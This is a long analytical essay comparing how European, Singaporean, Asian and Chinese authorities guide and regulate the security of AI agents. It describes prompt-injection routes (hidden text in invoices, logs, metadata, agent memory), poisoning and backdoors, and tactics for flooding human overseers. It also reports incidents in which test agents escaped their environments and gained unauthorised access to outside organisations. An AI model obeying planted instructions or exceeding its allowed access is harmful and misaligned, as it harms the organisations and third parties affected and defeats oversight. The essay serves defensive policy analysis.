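This assessment was out of date within about two months. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) recounts that in April Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview, saying it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser. The UK's AI Security Institute found it to be the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion from start to finish, though in the same tests it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. ANSSI and ENISA therefore differ in tone mainly because they wrote at different times, and ANSSI had itself thought full or nearly full automation plausible in the short to medium term.

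The other half of the French review, on AI systems as targets, has held up better. Attackers can corrupt a model's training data, plant a back door when a company installs the model, or feed it false information when someone uses it. ANSSI also warns about flaws in software that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting a model to outside tools. Models that write code sometimes invent the name of a software package, so attackers publish malware under that name and wait for someone to install it. ANSSI concludes that an attacker who compromises an AI system may reach everything connected to it if the organisation doesn't keep the system strictly separate from the rest of its network.

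### Six principles for a model nobody trusts

In *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025), subtitled "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems", ANSSI and its German counterpart, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), had already worked out what that separation might involve. The two agencies want to reduce three kinds of attack: evasion, which manipulates what a model reads so that it misbehaves; poisoning, which tampers with the data behind it; and privacy attacks, which extract confidential information. They propose six principles and leave the choice of technology open.

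Authentication and authorisation address the confused deputy problem. Before making a payment, the payment service would check which agent is requesting it, on whose behalf, and whether that person may pay this supplier, rather than accept any plausible request from the model.

Restrictions on input and output are the main defence against evasion. Ordinary software could strip hidden text from an invoice before the model reads it and reject any output other than a payment in the expected format. The output check is more dependable, because a program can compare an account number with a list but can't recognise every possible wording of an attack.

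Sandboxing limits the damage when those checks fail. If the agent handles each supplier's invoices in a fresh, closed session, a hidden instruction from one supplier can't extract another's bills. Sandboxing also limits a poisoned tool, which can reach only what is inside the session.

Monitoring, reporting and controlling deal with attacks that get through unnoticed. An agent that suddenly sends fifty emails to an unknown address should trigger an alert, and a person or another program needs a way to stop it. Threat intelligence, or current information about attackers' methods, keeps the filters and alerts up to date. It could also warn the company that criminals have tampered with a model or tool it uses. Awareness concerns mistakes by staff, such as pasting confidential contracts into a chatbot or no longer checking payments because the agent has always been right.

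The design treats the model as untrusted even though it operates inside the organisation, which is close to David C's advice to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can call. It does not make the model itself more reliable. Presenting the paper on its website, ANSSI (2026) also stresses transparent decisions and human supervision of critical ones. The approach is demanding for a small company. ENISA, which also favours zero trust, concedes that it requires "a deep transformational process".

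BSI has since covered evasion attacks in more detail. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* describes attackers hiding instructions in websites, emails or code files, so "evasion" here largely means prompt injection. *BSI*, a summary by the software company ayedo, lists invisible text, file metadata and compressed archives among the hiding places. Logs are a less obvious hiding place. If an attacker enters an instruction as the user name in a login form, the system records it, and an agent that later reviews the log will read it.

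BSI arranges its countermeasures on four levels, starting with the model and the software immediately around it. Filters check text before and after the model processes it. Developers can also put untrusted text between special markers and tell the model to treat it as data. If David C is right about tokens, these markers can help only somewhat, and BSI seems to agree. It writes that there is "no single bullet proof solution", and Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* describes the measures as making attacks harder without guaranteeing immunity. The British centre puts more weight on changing what the agent is able to do, though each agency would probably accept the other's measures.

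### What EU law requires of an agent

The AI Act sorts AI systems by use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires providers to make high-risk systems resilient against outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, including through poisoned data and inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden instruction probably counts as such an input, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection.

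Under this scheme, the recruitment system in David C's example would be high-risk, but the invoice agent would not, even though it can empty a bank account. General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the same office agent might book travel one day and rank CVs the next. A company that turns a general system to a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider under the Act, with all of a provider's duties, and a manager may trigger this change with a single new request without realising it. The timetable also varies by use. In July 2026 the Commission still wrote that AI in critical infrastructure "will be considered high-risk".

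Rules for the models inside agents took effect sooner. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. A code of practice sets out how. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information and access for testing, ordering changes, and fining companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that transparency duties started on the same day. Customers who write to a support agent should be able to tell that it is AI.

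The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products regardless of their use. A firm that sells accounting software with a built-in invoice agent, for example, must design the product securely and deal with flaws throughout its life. Manufacturers' duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting was due to start on 11 September 2026, and the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027. An agent that customers reach only through a website may fall outside the Act, which mostly leaves pure online services to other laws.

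The Act is hard to apply to prompt injection. It requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, on the basis of a risk assessment. Agents' vulnerability to prompt injection is well known in the industry and may never be completely fixed, so a strict reading would keep most agents off the market. Regulators will presumably accept a product that limits the harm a hijacked agent can do, in which case the law would in effect require something like the German and French principles.

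NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important organisations, applies to the organisation that runs the agent. It covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, banking and public administration. A hospital, for example, must manage the risks to its networks, control access, check its suppliers and send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. These duties are the same whether an agent or a badly written script caused the incident. National governments were required to put the directive into law by October 2024, but in July 2026 the Commission was still telling them to do so urgently.

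### The Commission's action plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, the same day as ENISA's paper, contains no new rules for agents. The Commission argues that the existing laws, if governments implement them effectively, are "robust to technological and threat developments". The plan refers throughout to models and systems, and doesn't explain how the duties divide when one company supplies a model, another builds an agent on it and a third connects the agent to its bank. The plan mentions prompt injection in part of one sentence, which tells organisations to reduce the risk in line with the relevant provisions of the AI Act. The Commission doesn't specify which provisions, or what applies to an agent that isn't high-risk.

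Most of the plan concerns access to powerful models and readiness for attacks that use them. By the end of 2026 the Commission wants a testing platform where organisations can try out AI for cyber defence, a campaign to repair critical open-source software, and a "Blueprint" on how developers should give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The Blueprint will create no new obligations for developers. A European capacity to evaluate models is due in 2027.

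The worry about access had a precedent. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect disabled them for every customer. The Commission therefore wants contingency measures for the loss of a model and, in the longer run, European models, which it estimates would cost hundreds of billions of euros. For a hospital that relies on an American model, sudden withdrawal is as much a security problem as a hijacked agent, but there is little reason for the joint guidance to discuss it at length, since two of its six agencies belong to the US government, which issued the directive.

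### Whether anyone is responsible for deployed agents

The best argument for Europe's arrangement is that it gives each duty to the only party that can carry it out. A model's developer can test it for dangerous abilities, the software firm can repair its product, and the hospital can restrict what the agent can access. The laws also avoid the disagreement over definitions between the joint guidance and the Singaporean and Chinese documents, because NIS2 applies to a hospital's systems whether or not they count as agents. Unlike the joint guidance, these laws carry penalties.

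Csernatoni and Pawlak object that cyber rules assume human attackers, identifiable operators and attacks that proceed one step at a time. Their example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026 and soon had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, with only about 17,000 people behind them. A misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million of the tokens that agents use to log in to services. The leak was an ordinary security failure with a standard remedy, but it would be much harder to establish which of those people should be held responsible for what an agent did afterwards, particularly if a thief was using its token.

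Gaps in responsibility can also arise in more ordinary cases. Suppose the company with the invoice agent makes furniture and employs thirty people. It is normally too small for NIS2, and paying bills is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act binds the firm that sold the software, and the Commission's AI Office looks at the underlying model. The furniture maker decides whether to let the agent pay anyone any amount, and none of these laws regulates that decision. Data protection law would apply if personal data leaked, but not if a payment went to the wrong company. The gap is limited because large hospitals and power companies have clear duties, but Europe has many small firms, as the Belgian cyber agency notes in ENISA's paper.

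Another gap concerns agents that escape their test environments. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office has demanded information from both companies about two incidents from the summer, having judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient. An OpenAI agent had got out of its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, probably in part because its duties fall on companies that place a model on the European market, whereas these agents did their damage during tests.

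*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts among legal experts about how far the EU's powers reach. Capacity is also a problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The EU might be able to close the gap for small firms without a new law. ENISA could publish advice on permissions, sandboxing and prompt injection for any organisation that runs an agent, much as the six agencies did in May. In its plan, the Commission asks ENISA for guidance on protecting against AI-powered threats and on using AI in cyber security work, but this would be of limited help to a small firm that uses an agent to handle invoices.

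## Guidance from Singapore, Japan, South Korea and India

Three government bodies in Singapore have published the kind of advice on AI agents that Europe's small firms lack. A small firm there could look up how to restrict an agent that handles its invoices, though it would not be fined for ignoring the advice. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) covers the security of agents in an addendum to its earlier guidelines on AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also covers who is accountable for an agent and what its users need to know. GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, has a method for working out an agent's risks from what it can do.

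### Three layers of threat and two bad outcomes

CSA released the final addendum on 17 June 2026, almost eight months after the draft. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to read the addendum alongside CSA's 2024 general guidelines on securing AI systems. The addendum includes three use cases with different levels of autonomy: coding assistants, fraud detection and client onboarding.

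Client onboarding illustrates how CSA classifies threats. Suppose a bank uses three agents to open accounts for companies. The first reads and summarises the registration papers that the applicant uploads. The second looks the company up online. The third scores the risk and, if the score is good enough, opens the account.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), which summarised the final addendum, lists three layers of threat to such a system. Classical threats, such as the theft of an administrator's password, would exist without any AI. Inherited threats come from the language model, which might follow an instruction hidden in the registration papers or invent a registration number. The third layer is specific to agents. A false note that one applicant plants in an agent's memory could affect the next applicant's case, or the first agent could pass a corrupted summary to the third agent,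 which can open accounts.

A real attack could easily involve all three layers. A thief might use a stolen password to put a false note in an agent's memory, and the model would then act on it. The layers still help divide up the work, since the bank's security team already knows how to deal with stolen passwords but may never have thought about an agent's memory.

In a discussion paper also called *Securing Agentic AI*, CSA and the research organisation FAR.AI describe conventional security controls as necessary but not sufficient for agents, and list open problems that need more investment. The tone is quite different from the six agencies' statement that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. The practical disagreement is smaller, because they also concede that nobody can yet test agents reliably.

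CSA identifies rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as the two main risks from agents. A rogue action is any unintended or harmful act, including a mistake. The bank's agents would commit one if a hidden instruction led them to open an account for a shell company, or if they misread a date and turned away a legitimate customer. Baker McKenzie defines disclosure as an attacker manipulating an agent into revealing sensitive data, such as another client's passport. Under that definition, an agent that emailed the passport to the wrong person without an attacker's involvement would have committed a rogue action instead.

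The addendum doesn't specifically address AI safety, fairness or transparency, and it excludes attackers' use of AI for cyberattacks and scams. The last exclusion is fairly clear, and the six agencies mostly make it too. The safety exclusion is harder to apply, because many people would call an agent's unprompted mistake a safety problem, but CSA counts it as a rogue action. The bank can ignore the boundary between safety and security when it sets permissions. If an agent can't open an account without a valid registration number, that restriction blocks an invalid number whether it came from a forger or from the model.

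### Following a stranger's document through a bank

CSA's method starts with a risk assessment of a particular system. Baker McKenzie lists four steps, which the bank might carry out as follows:

1. **Assess the level of autonomy.** The bank establishes how far the agents choose their own steps. If they always read, search and score in that order, staff can predict most of what will happen. An agent that decides for itself which databases to search is much harder to predict.
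2. **Model the threats.** Staff draw the workflow and mark every point where an outsider can put something into it. Here those points are the uploaded papers, the applicant's website and any emails the applicant sends.
3. **Identify the risks that come with each capability.** Web search exposes the second agent to malicious pages. If the first agent can open existing clients' files, it can also leak them.
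4. **Choose security controls.** The bank might block the first agent from existing clients' files, and have an ordinary program check the registration number against the official register before the third agent can open an account.

In the draft, CSA also recommended taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system. A stranger wrote the registration papers, so the bank treats them as tainted. The first agent's summary is also tainted, because a hidden instruction may have shaped it, and so is the risk score that the third agent bases on the summary. If a good score is enough to open an account, the stranger's text has a clear path to a rogue action. Checking the official register blocks that path for companies that don't exist, but a real company could still hide an instruction in its papers to improve its score.

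Organisations can use taint tracing to apply the rule in David C's post for the British centre that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The bank's map shows where that rule applies and where it no longer needs to.

The method works best when the organisation knows the workflow in advance, as a bank does when it opens accounts. A general office assistant might read a supplier's email, search the web, edit a spreadsheet and write to a colleague, in an order that changes every day. A map of that agent would connect almost everything to almost everything. Taint also spreads quickly. Once the assistant has read one outside email, a strict rule would treat everything it writes afterwards as suspect and block most of the actions that make it useful. The map mainly helps the organisation see that it has granted such an agent too much access.

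### What industry asked for

CSA invited comments on the draft. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies there, submitted *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025). Two of its ten points are about taint tracing. The chamber asked how companies could find tainted flows without building "entirely new, resource-intensive systems", and how each company should decide what to trust, since the answer varies by industry and size.

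The chamber also picked out a threat called "Overwhelming Human In the Loop", which CSA took from the security organisation OWASP. An agent can send its supervisor so many requests that the supervisor stops checking them properly. The chamber asked what would count as the "adequate human oversight" that CSA recommended, especially for irreversible decisions and for agents that act faster than people can follow. Its other requests included examples of regular penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in, and a reference to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. On personal data, it preferred that CSA build on existing certifications instead of adding requirements.

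The chamber was pleased that the addendum would not be mandatory, but asked which controls and processes industry "is expected to implement". Companies may have good reason to treat voluntary advice as an expectation. If an agent leaks a client's data, the client's lawyers will probably ask whether the company followed the published advice, which is easier to answer if the advice is specific.

CrowdStrike's *Request for Comment Response* (2025) was also favourable, strongly supporting a risk-based approach and welcoming the focus on capabilities. Neither response is neutral, because CrowdStrike is a security software company that can sell products to carry out some of the recommendations, and the chamber's members would have to pay for any compulsory ones. The chamber's practical questions are more informative than its praise because they show where companies expected difficulties.

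Like the draft, the final addendum is voluntary and uses a method based on capabilities and mapped workflows. It advises organisations to reassess their risks periodically and after significant changes to a system, which is close to the chamber's request for regular testing after such changes. Baker McKenzie also reports that customers who rent an agent as an online service can use the assessment to raise specific security concerns with the vendor. The furniture maker, for example, can't rewrite its accounting software but could ask whether the agent is able to add a new payee.

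Baker McKenzie's summary gives no general answer to the chamber's question about adequate oversight. It says organisations should consider for themselves whether their security controls, including human oversight, remain adequate. The firm observes that no single solution fits everyone, which is probably true.

### Deriving risks from what an agent can do

GovTech's approach is the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue that assessing every agent in depth from scratch becomes unsustainable once an organisation has many of them. They therefore want a shared list of risks that different teams can apply to their own agents.

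They look for risks in three places. The first is an agent's components: its language model, instructions, tools and memory. The second is the design of the whole system, meaning how its agents connect, what each may access and how people monitor them. The third is the system's capabilities, or the actions it can take on its own. They list 13 capabilities, such as running code, searching the internet, making business transactions and sending official communications without human oversight.

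The focus on capabilities is the main new idea. Search tools from different companies all let an agent search the web, so they create much the same risk. But a single tool for the code-sharing site GitHub can let an agent both read code and change it. If an organisation wrote rules for each tool, its rulebook would be enormous and go out of date every month. Khoo and colleagues also argue that people without technical training can understand risks more easily when they are described as actions. A finance manager may not know what a tool server is, but will understand "this program can pay people".

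Next, they ask how a failure happens and what harm it does. They distinguish three kinds of failure. The agent may perform badly, an outsider may manipulate it, or one of its tools or resources may malfunction. The possible harms fall into nine categories, four under security and five under safety. They give three examples of how to combine the parts:

| Risk | Where it comes from | How it fails | Harm |
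|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overwhelms a database with poor or repeated queries | Capability: managing files and data | The agent performs badly | Security of applications and infrastructure |
| A malicious website injects instructions | Capability: internet and search access | An outsider manipulates the agent | All security and safety categories |
| A tool doesn't correctly check a user's identity or permissions before a privileged action | Component: tools | The tool malfunctions | Security of identity and access |

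The GovTech method separates risks that the joint guidance groups together. The six agencies classify the deletion of the firewall logs as a behaviour risk, although the agent did what the insider asked and the system failed to check the insider's permissions. This case resembles the last example in the table, where the fault lies with the tool. In the version where an honest administrator asks for more disk space and the agent picks the wrong files, the fault lies with the agent. The logs are lost in both cases, but the remedies differ, and an organisation using the GovTech method would have to record the two risks separately.

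The framework has 20 possible sources of risk: four components, three parts of the design and 13 capabilities. Each can be paired with three kinds of failure and nine harms, which makes 540 combinations, many of them nonsensical. Khoo and colleagues tell organisations to use their judgement, and suggest keeping only the risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the list short, but it could exclude a new kind of failure until it has harmed someone. The UK AI Security Institute didn't foresee that its test agents would use their internet access against real people, and a list of documented cases might not have helped.

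Oddly, the nine harms do not include financial loss. The framework lists payments among the capabilities and fraud under illegal activities, but it has no obvious category for an agent that pays the same invoice twice by mistake. The nearest is probably "unintended use of applications". Khoo and colleagues say the categories are only a rough guide, so a company could add its own.

For each risk, the framework recommends security controls that either make a failure less likely or limit the damage. It ranks these controls at three levels of importance, and an organisation that adopts the framework has to apply the most basic ones, which it calls "cardinal". Systems with more capabilities get closer scrutiny. That is a sensible default, but counting capabilities can mislead. An agent that can only make payments, but of any size and to anyone, may be more dangerous than one that can search, summarise,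 translate and draw. Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain even after an organisation applies several controls.

They are also sceptical about taint tracing, which CSA uses. They include it among the security methods that rely on threat modelling, and call this approach highly complex, especially for developers who aren't trained in cyber security. The chamber's questions suggest they have a point. However, a list of capabilities can't show how a stranger's document reaches the program that opens accounts, because this depends on how the parts connect. CSA combines the two methods, which takes more work but seems better than using either alone.

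### IMDA on accountability and users

IMDA's model framework covers both security and how people respond to agents. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) gives unauthorised payments and theft of personal data as examples of the risks, and both would also concern CSA. IMDA is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much because it has been reliable before.

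Automation bias gets worse as agents get better. If the invoice agent makes a mistake every day, the clerk who supervises it will check its work carefully. After six months without a mistake, the clerk may approve a payment to the wrong company without opening the invoice. A map of the workflow wouldn't show this difference, because the agent's permissions haven't changed.

Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) describes IMDA's main recommendations. Organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and set checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. They should test agents before use and monitor them throughout their life cycle. Users should know when they are dealing with an agent, and the people who oversee agents need training. The framework applies to agents that a company buys as well as those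 it builds.

The six agencies treat accountability mainly as a problem of evidence, because investigators need to reconstruct which agent did what. IMDA is more concerned with whether people can still exercise responsibility while the agent is running. A company needs both, since the furniture maker could use perfect logs to trace exactly how its money went to the wrong supplier, but the logs wouldn't have made the clerk open the invoice.

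IMDA developed the framework in consultation with large technology companies and firms that test AI, and calls it a "living document". Some of those companies sell related products or services. Computer Weekly quotes a Google Cloud director who praised shared responsibility and pointed to Google's own standards for communication and payments between agents. Resaro, which sells AI testing, said that the framework filled a critical gap. Their support shows that industry finds the advice acceptable, but it is weak evidence that the advice reduces harm. IMDA was also preparing guidelines for testing applications that use agents, which could eventually help to establish whether it does.

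### How the three documents fit together

The three documents suit different stages of a project. A manager deciding whether to use an agent, and responsible for it afterward, would start with IMDA's document. The developers could then go through GovTech's list of capabilities, and the security team could use CSA's method to find where an attacker might get in. This order is optional, and the documents overlap on access limits, monitoring and human oversight.

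CSA probably drew on GovTech's work. Baker McKenzie reports that CSA advises organisations to choose controls for risks specific to an agent's "capabilities, components, and design", the same three sources of risk that Khoo and colleagues use. CSA's advisory on an agent called OpenClaw also refers readers to an IMDA case study on deploying it responsibly, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*.

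GovTech and CSA differ most in what they count as harm. GovTech's list includes hate speech, biased decisions and false information as well as data breaches. CSA leaves out fairness and most of AI safety. If the bank's agents turned away applicants from one ethnic group more often than others, GovTech's framework would list this as a safety risk, but CSA's addendum wouldn't specifically cover it, so a bank that read only the addendum could miss the problem even if its agents were secure.

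### Is voluntary guidance enough?

The best argument for guidance of this kind is that an agent's danger depends on details no regulator can know in advance. The same language model could summarise minutes for a sports club or open accounts for a bank. A law strict enough for the bank would be far too strict for the club, and a law that suited both would probably require little more than "reasonable care". When the bank maps its own workflow, it finds the point where a stranger's document can lead to a new account, and it can spend its money on securing that point.

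Governments can also issue and revise voluntary advice faster than they can pass laws. IMDA revised its framework within four months of publishing it, while the EU's AI Act took years to negotiate. Advice can also influence companies through contracts, without an official order. If enough customers ask vendors the questions that CSA suggests, vendors with poor answers will lose business.

An obvious objection is that the guidance is not binding. A careless company, which is more likely to harm other people, can ignore the addendum, and a careful bank would have mapped its workflow without it. Market pressure is weak because customers usually cannot tell which companies are careful. A loan applicant, for example, cannot inspect the lender's map of tainted data.

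Self-assessment is also weak because the company that wants to deploy an agent decides how autonomous it is, which risks to include and whether oversight is adequate. A manager under pressure to launch can complete the whole assessment and reach the conclusion they had already chosen. An independent auditor could catch this, but would need an agreed definition of "adequate", and so far each company has to define it for itself.

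The objection is strongest for banks, hospitals and power companies, where a mistake can hurt many people who had no say in the decision. Singapore's CSA already has legal powers over the owners of critical computer systems, so it could require them to carry out the assessment and show the results to an inspector. It could keep the advice voluntary for everyone else, which is probably enough for the sports club.

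### Japan, South Korea and India

The best-known official documents from Japan, South Korea and India are about AI in general and offer less guidance on agents than Singapore's do. In September 2024, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a red-teaming guide that covers attacks on systems built on language models, including prompt injection. Much of it therefore applies to agents, but it is written for testers and has no advice on which permissions a company should give an agent.

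South Korea has a binding law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day IMDA launched its framework. Like the EU's AI Act, the Korean law attaches duties to sensitive uses and to particular kinds of AI, and has no separate category for agents. A Korean bank that uses an agent to assess loans may therefore have legal duties that a Singaporean bank doesn't, but the law doesn't identify where a hidden instruction could enter the bank's system.

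India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, issued technical guidelines in July 2025 on bills of materials (lists of components), including one for AI systems. A company can use such a list to check whether a flaw found in a model or another component affects its agent. The Indian government's AI governance guidelines, published that November, rely mainly on voluntary measures and existing law. This approach is close to Singapore's but lacks its detailed method for agents.

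## China: technical security, social order and industrial policy in one framework

Singapore's CSA excludes fairness, most of AI safety and attackers' own use of AI from its advice on agents. Chinese officials put all of these in the same framework as data poisoning, and add unemployment, emotional dependence and unwelcome political content. Much of their advice to companies is ordinary security advice that the six agencies behind the joint guidance could have written. The rest is easier to understand given that China's lead agency is an internet regulator and censor that works with ministries whose main job is economic growth.

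### Who speaks for China

China has no single AI law. Its regulators prefer to write narrow rules for each new technology, an approach that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls "small-incision", and otherwise rely on general laws about data and network security. The Cyberspace Administration, which is also the office of a Communist Party commission, writes most of the narrow rules. It is responsible for both network security and policing what Chinese websites publish. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and helps write its technical standards. Other regulators, such as those for health and finance, supervise AI in their own fields.

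Institutes under several ministries, two of the largest state banks, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Xiaomi helped the standards committee TC260 draft *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a guide to safe AI applications that the committee put out for comment in January. Some companies therefore help to write the advice that regulators may later use to judge them.

CNCERT, the national emergency response centre, handles network attacks and is the nearest Chinese counterpart to CISA. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places both CNCERT and TC260 under the Cyberspace Administration. CNCERT organised the drafting of TC260's Framework 2.0. In March 2026 it also helped to write advice on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026).

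The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, is the nearest counterpart to the intelligence services behind the joint guidance. It warns the public about spying and leaks, but it is not among the three bodies that issued the Implementation Opinions. In Britain and Australia, agencies with roots in intelligence write the main advice on AI agents, and that advice focuses on intruders. China's internet regulator has a much wider remit, which probably explains much of the difference in scope.

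### Framework 2.0: three categories and five levels

TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. It sorts nearly thirty risks into three categories. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as the invoice agent's model inventing an account number. Application risks come from its use, for example when a criminal gets an agent to write false invoices. Derivative risks are the wider effects once many people use AI, such as accounts clerks losing their jobs or data centres straining the electricity supply.

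Accounts differ on how new this scheme was. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that version 1.0 had two categories and version 2.0 added derivative risks. Geopolitechs finds all three in version 1.0. They disagree mostly about headings. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) mentioned social effects, but Sheehan and Singer describe its one reference to labour as brief and ambiguous. In version 2.0, TC260 says plainly that demand for traditional labour is falling, and worries that reliance on AI could erode people's ability to learn and create independently.

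Version 2.0 also covers weapons in more detail. AI models learn from large amounts of text that may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some can look up further documents before they answer. In the passage that China Daily quotes, TC260 warns that terrorists could use such systems to design and make these weapons. One of its countermeasures is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. That alone would do little to stop an agent with web access from finding the material online.

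TC260 also seriously addresses open models, which anyone can download and modify, for the first time. A flaw in a popular model can spread to every product that companies build on it, and criminals can train their own malicious versions. To deal with spreading flaws, TC260 proposes stronger assessment of them, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Chinese developers publish many open models with their government's general support, so a stricter response would have been politically difficult.

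Version 1.0 contained only the idea of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 grades the risk itself at five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on what people use the system for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The scheme is fairly abstract, and TC260 leaves each sector's regulators to adapt it.

Scale is the most interesting of these factors. An invoice agent that pays one in every thousand bills twice is a nuisance to a single company, and a company that followed CSA's method would have little reason to look further. If a million companies used the same agent, the double payments might become a problem for the banks. A national regulator is much better placed to notice that than any one company.

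TC260 also reorganised its practical advice. Version 1.0 addressed developers, providers and users separately, whereas version 2.0 follows a system from research to everyday use. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures, including a way to restore an earlier version of a model and a check on outside tools before deployment.

The framework isn't binding, but parts of it can become binding quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, which cover the labelling of AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risk. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. They also think the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, despite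 its official English translation and its references to global governance.

### Agents in Framework 3.0

Version 3.0, which replaced it on 14 September 2026, keeps the same basic approach but gives agents far more space. Its appendix on managing agents' risks fills about nine pages in Chinese, roughly three times the length of the appendix on grading. In the preface, TC260 describes AI's move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and names automated cyberattacks and the spread of online dangers into the physical world as new risks. It also urges vigilance about AI that improves itself.

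The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, in an interview in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), explains why agents and robots now have their own entries among the risks. Earlier internet regulation dealt largely with offline behaviour and information that people had moved online. Agents reverse this direction because their online actions have effects offline, such as when a warehouse robot is hijacked or a mistaken payment loses someone money.

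Chinese officials are fairly open about gaps in testing. Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre told state television that routine expert tests were still lacking for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of a state research institute described an assessment system in which companies test themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. The outside verification and spot checks would address the main weakness of Singapore's self-assessment.

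It is uncertain how much pressure the framework puts on companies. Although it is not mandatory, Wen calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes it to "the Chinese government" and does not mention a standards committee. A company that reads such coverage may well decide not to rely on the framework being voluntary.

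### The safety items in the Implementation Opinions

Earlier Chinese rules gave only limited guidance on agents, as Zhao explains in *China's new AI rules*. The Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026 were meant to help fill that gap. The Geopolitechs translation has 38 numbered items, ten of them in the section on safety.

That part begins with values. Item 5 tells officials to ensure that agents comply with the law and with "mainstream societal values", and to stop agents from using personal data or human-like behaviour to spread harmful values or exploit people. A shopping agent that learns what a customer can afford and steers them to the most expensive product would presumably count. The same item covers addiction and emotional dependence among children and the elderly. A secure agent working as its maker intended could still cause these harms.

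Items 6 and 7 cover limits on agents' behaviour. Officials are to distinguish decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those an agent may make alone. Developers are to build rules and guardrails into agents, and officials want to explore using blockchain to record what agents do in important settings. A blockchain is a shared record that makes later changes easy to detect. In the joint guidance's patching agent example, it could have preserved evidence of the agent's actions even after the insider had the firewall logs deleted, but it would not have prevented the deletion.

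Item 8 is the closest to the joint guidance. It covers data poisoning, loss of operational control, algorithm tampering, privacy leaks and system vulnerabilities. The proposed remedies include permission management and attack detection. The item doesn't name prompt injection, though officials could treat it as a system vulnerability.

Under item 9, officials are to secure the supply chain, including access to models, calls to outside services and the tools that users add to an agent. They also want to explore a system for sharing warnings. If someone found malware in an accounting plug-in, for example, other companies that had installed it would need to know the same day. Item 10 covers the misuse of agents for automated attacks, privacy violations, false information and fraud. The authorities want people and machines to work together to review and block harmful actions.

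Under Item 11, the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant regulator are to decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, and can require registration, testing and recalls under existing rules. Geopolitechs expects financial, medical, judicial and public-security agents to face the strictest requirements. For entertainment and office work, officials rely more on self-assessment, reporting and the rules of online platforms. The invoice agent is probably office software and would face lighter requirements, much as it does under European law.

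Under the remaining items, independent firms are to test and certify agents, and industry bodies are to set up voluntary credit ratings for companies in the business. A company that hid a defect or advertised falsely could lose its good rating and face "lawful disciplinary actions". Such ratings could help customers who can't inspect an agent themselves, if the industry bodies are willing to lower their own members' ratings.

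An official's explanation of the policy, as translated by Sinocism, is narrower than the policy itself. The official names three security risks: privacy leaks, agents exceeding their authority and loss of control over agents' behaviour. Any of the six Western agencies might have given a similar list.

### A plan to spread agents across the economy

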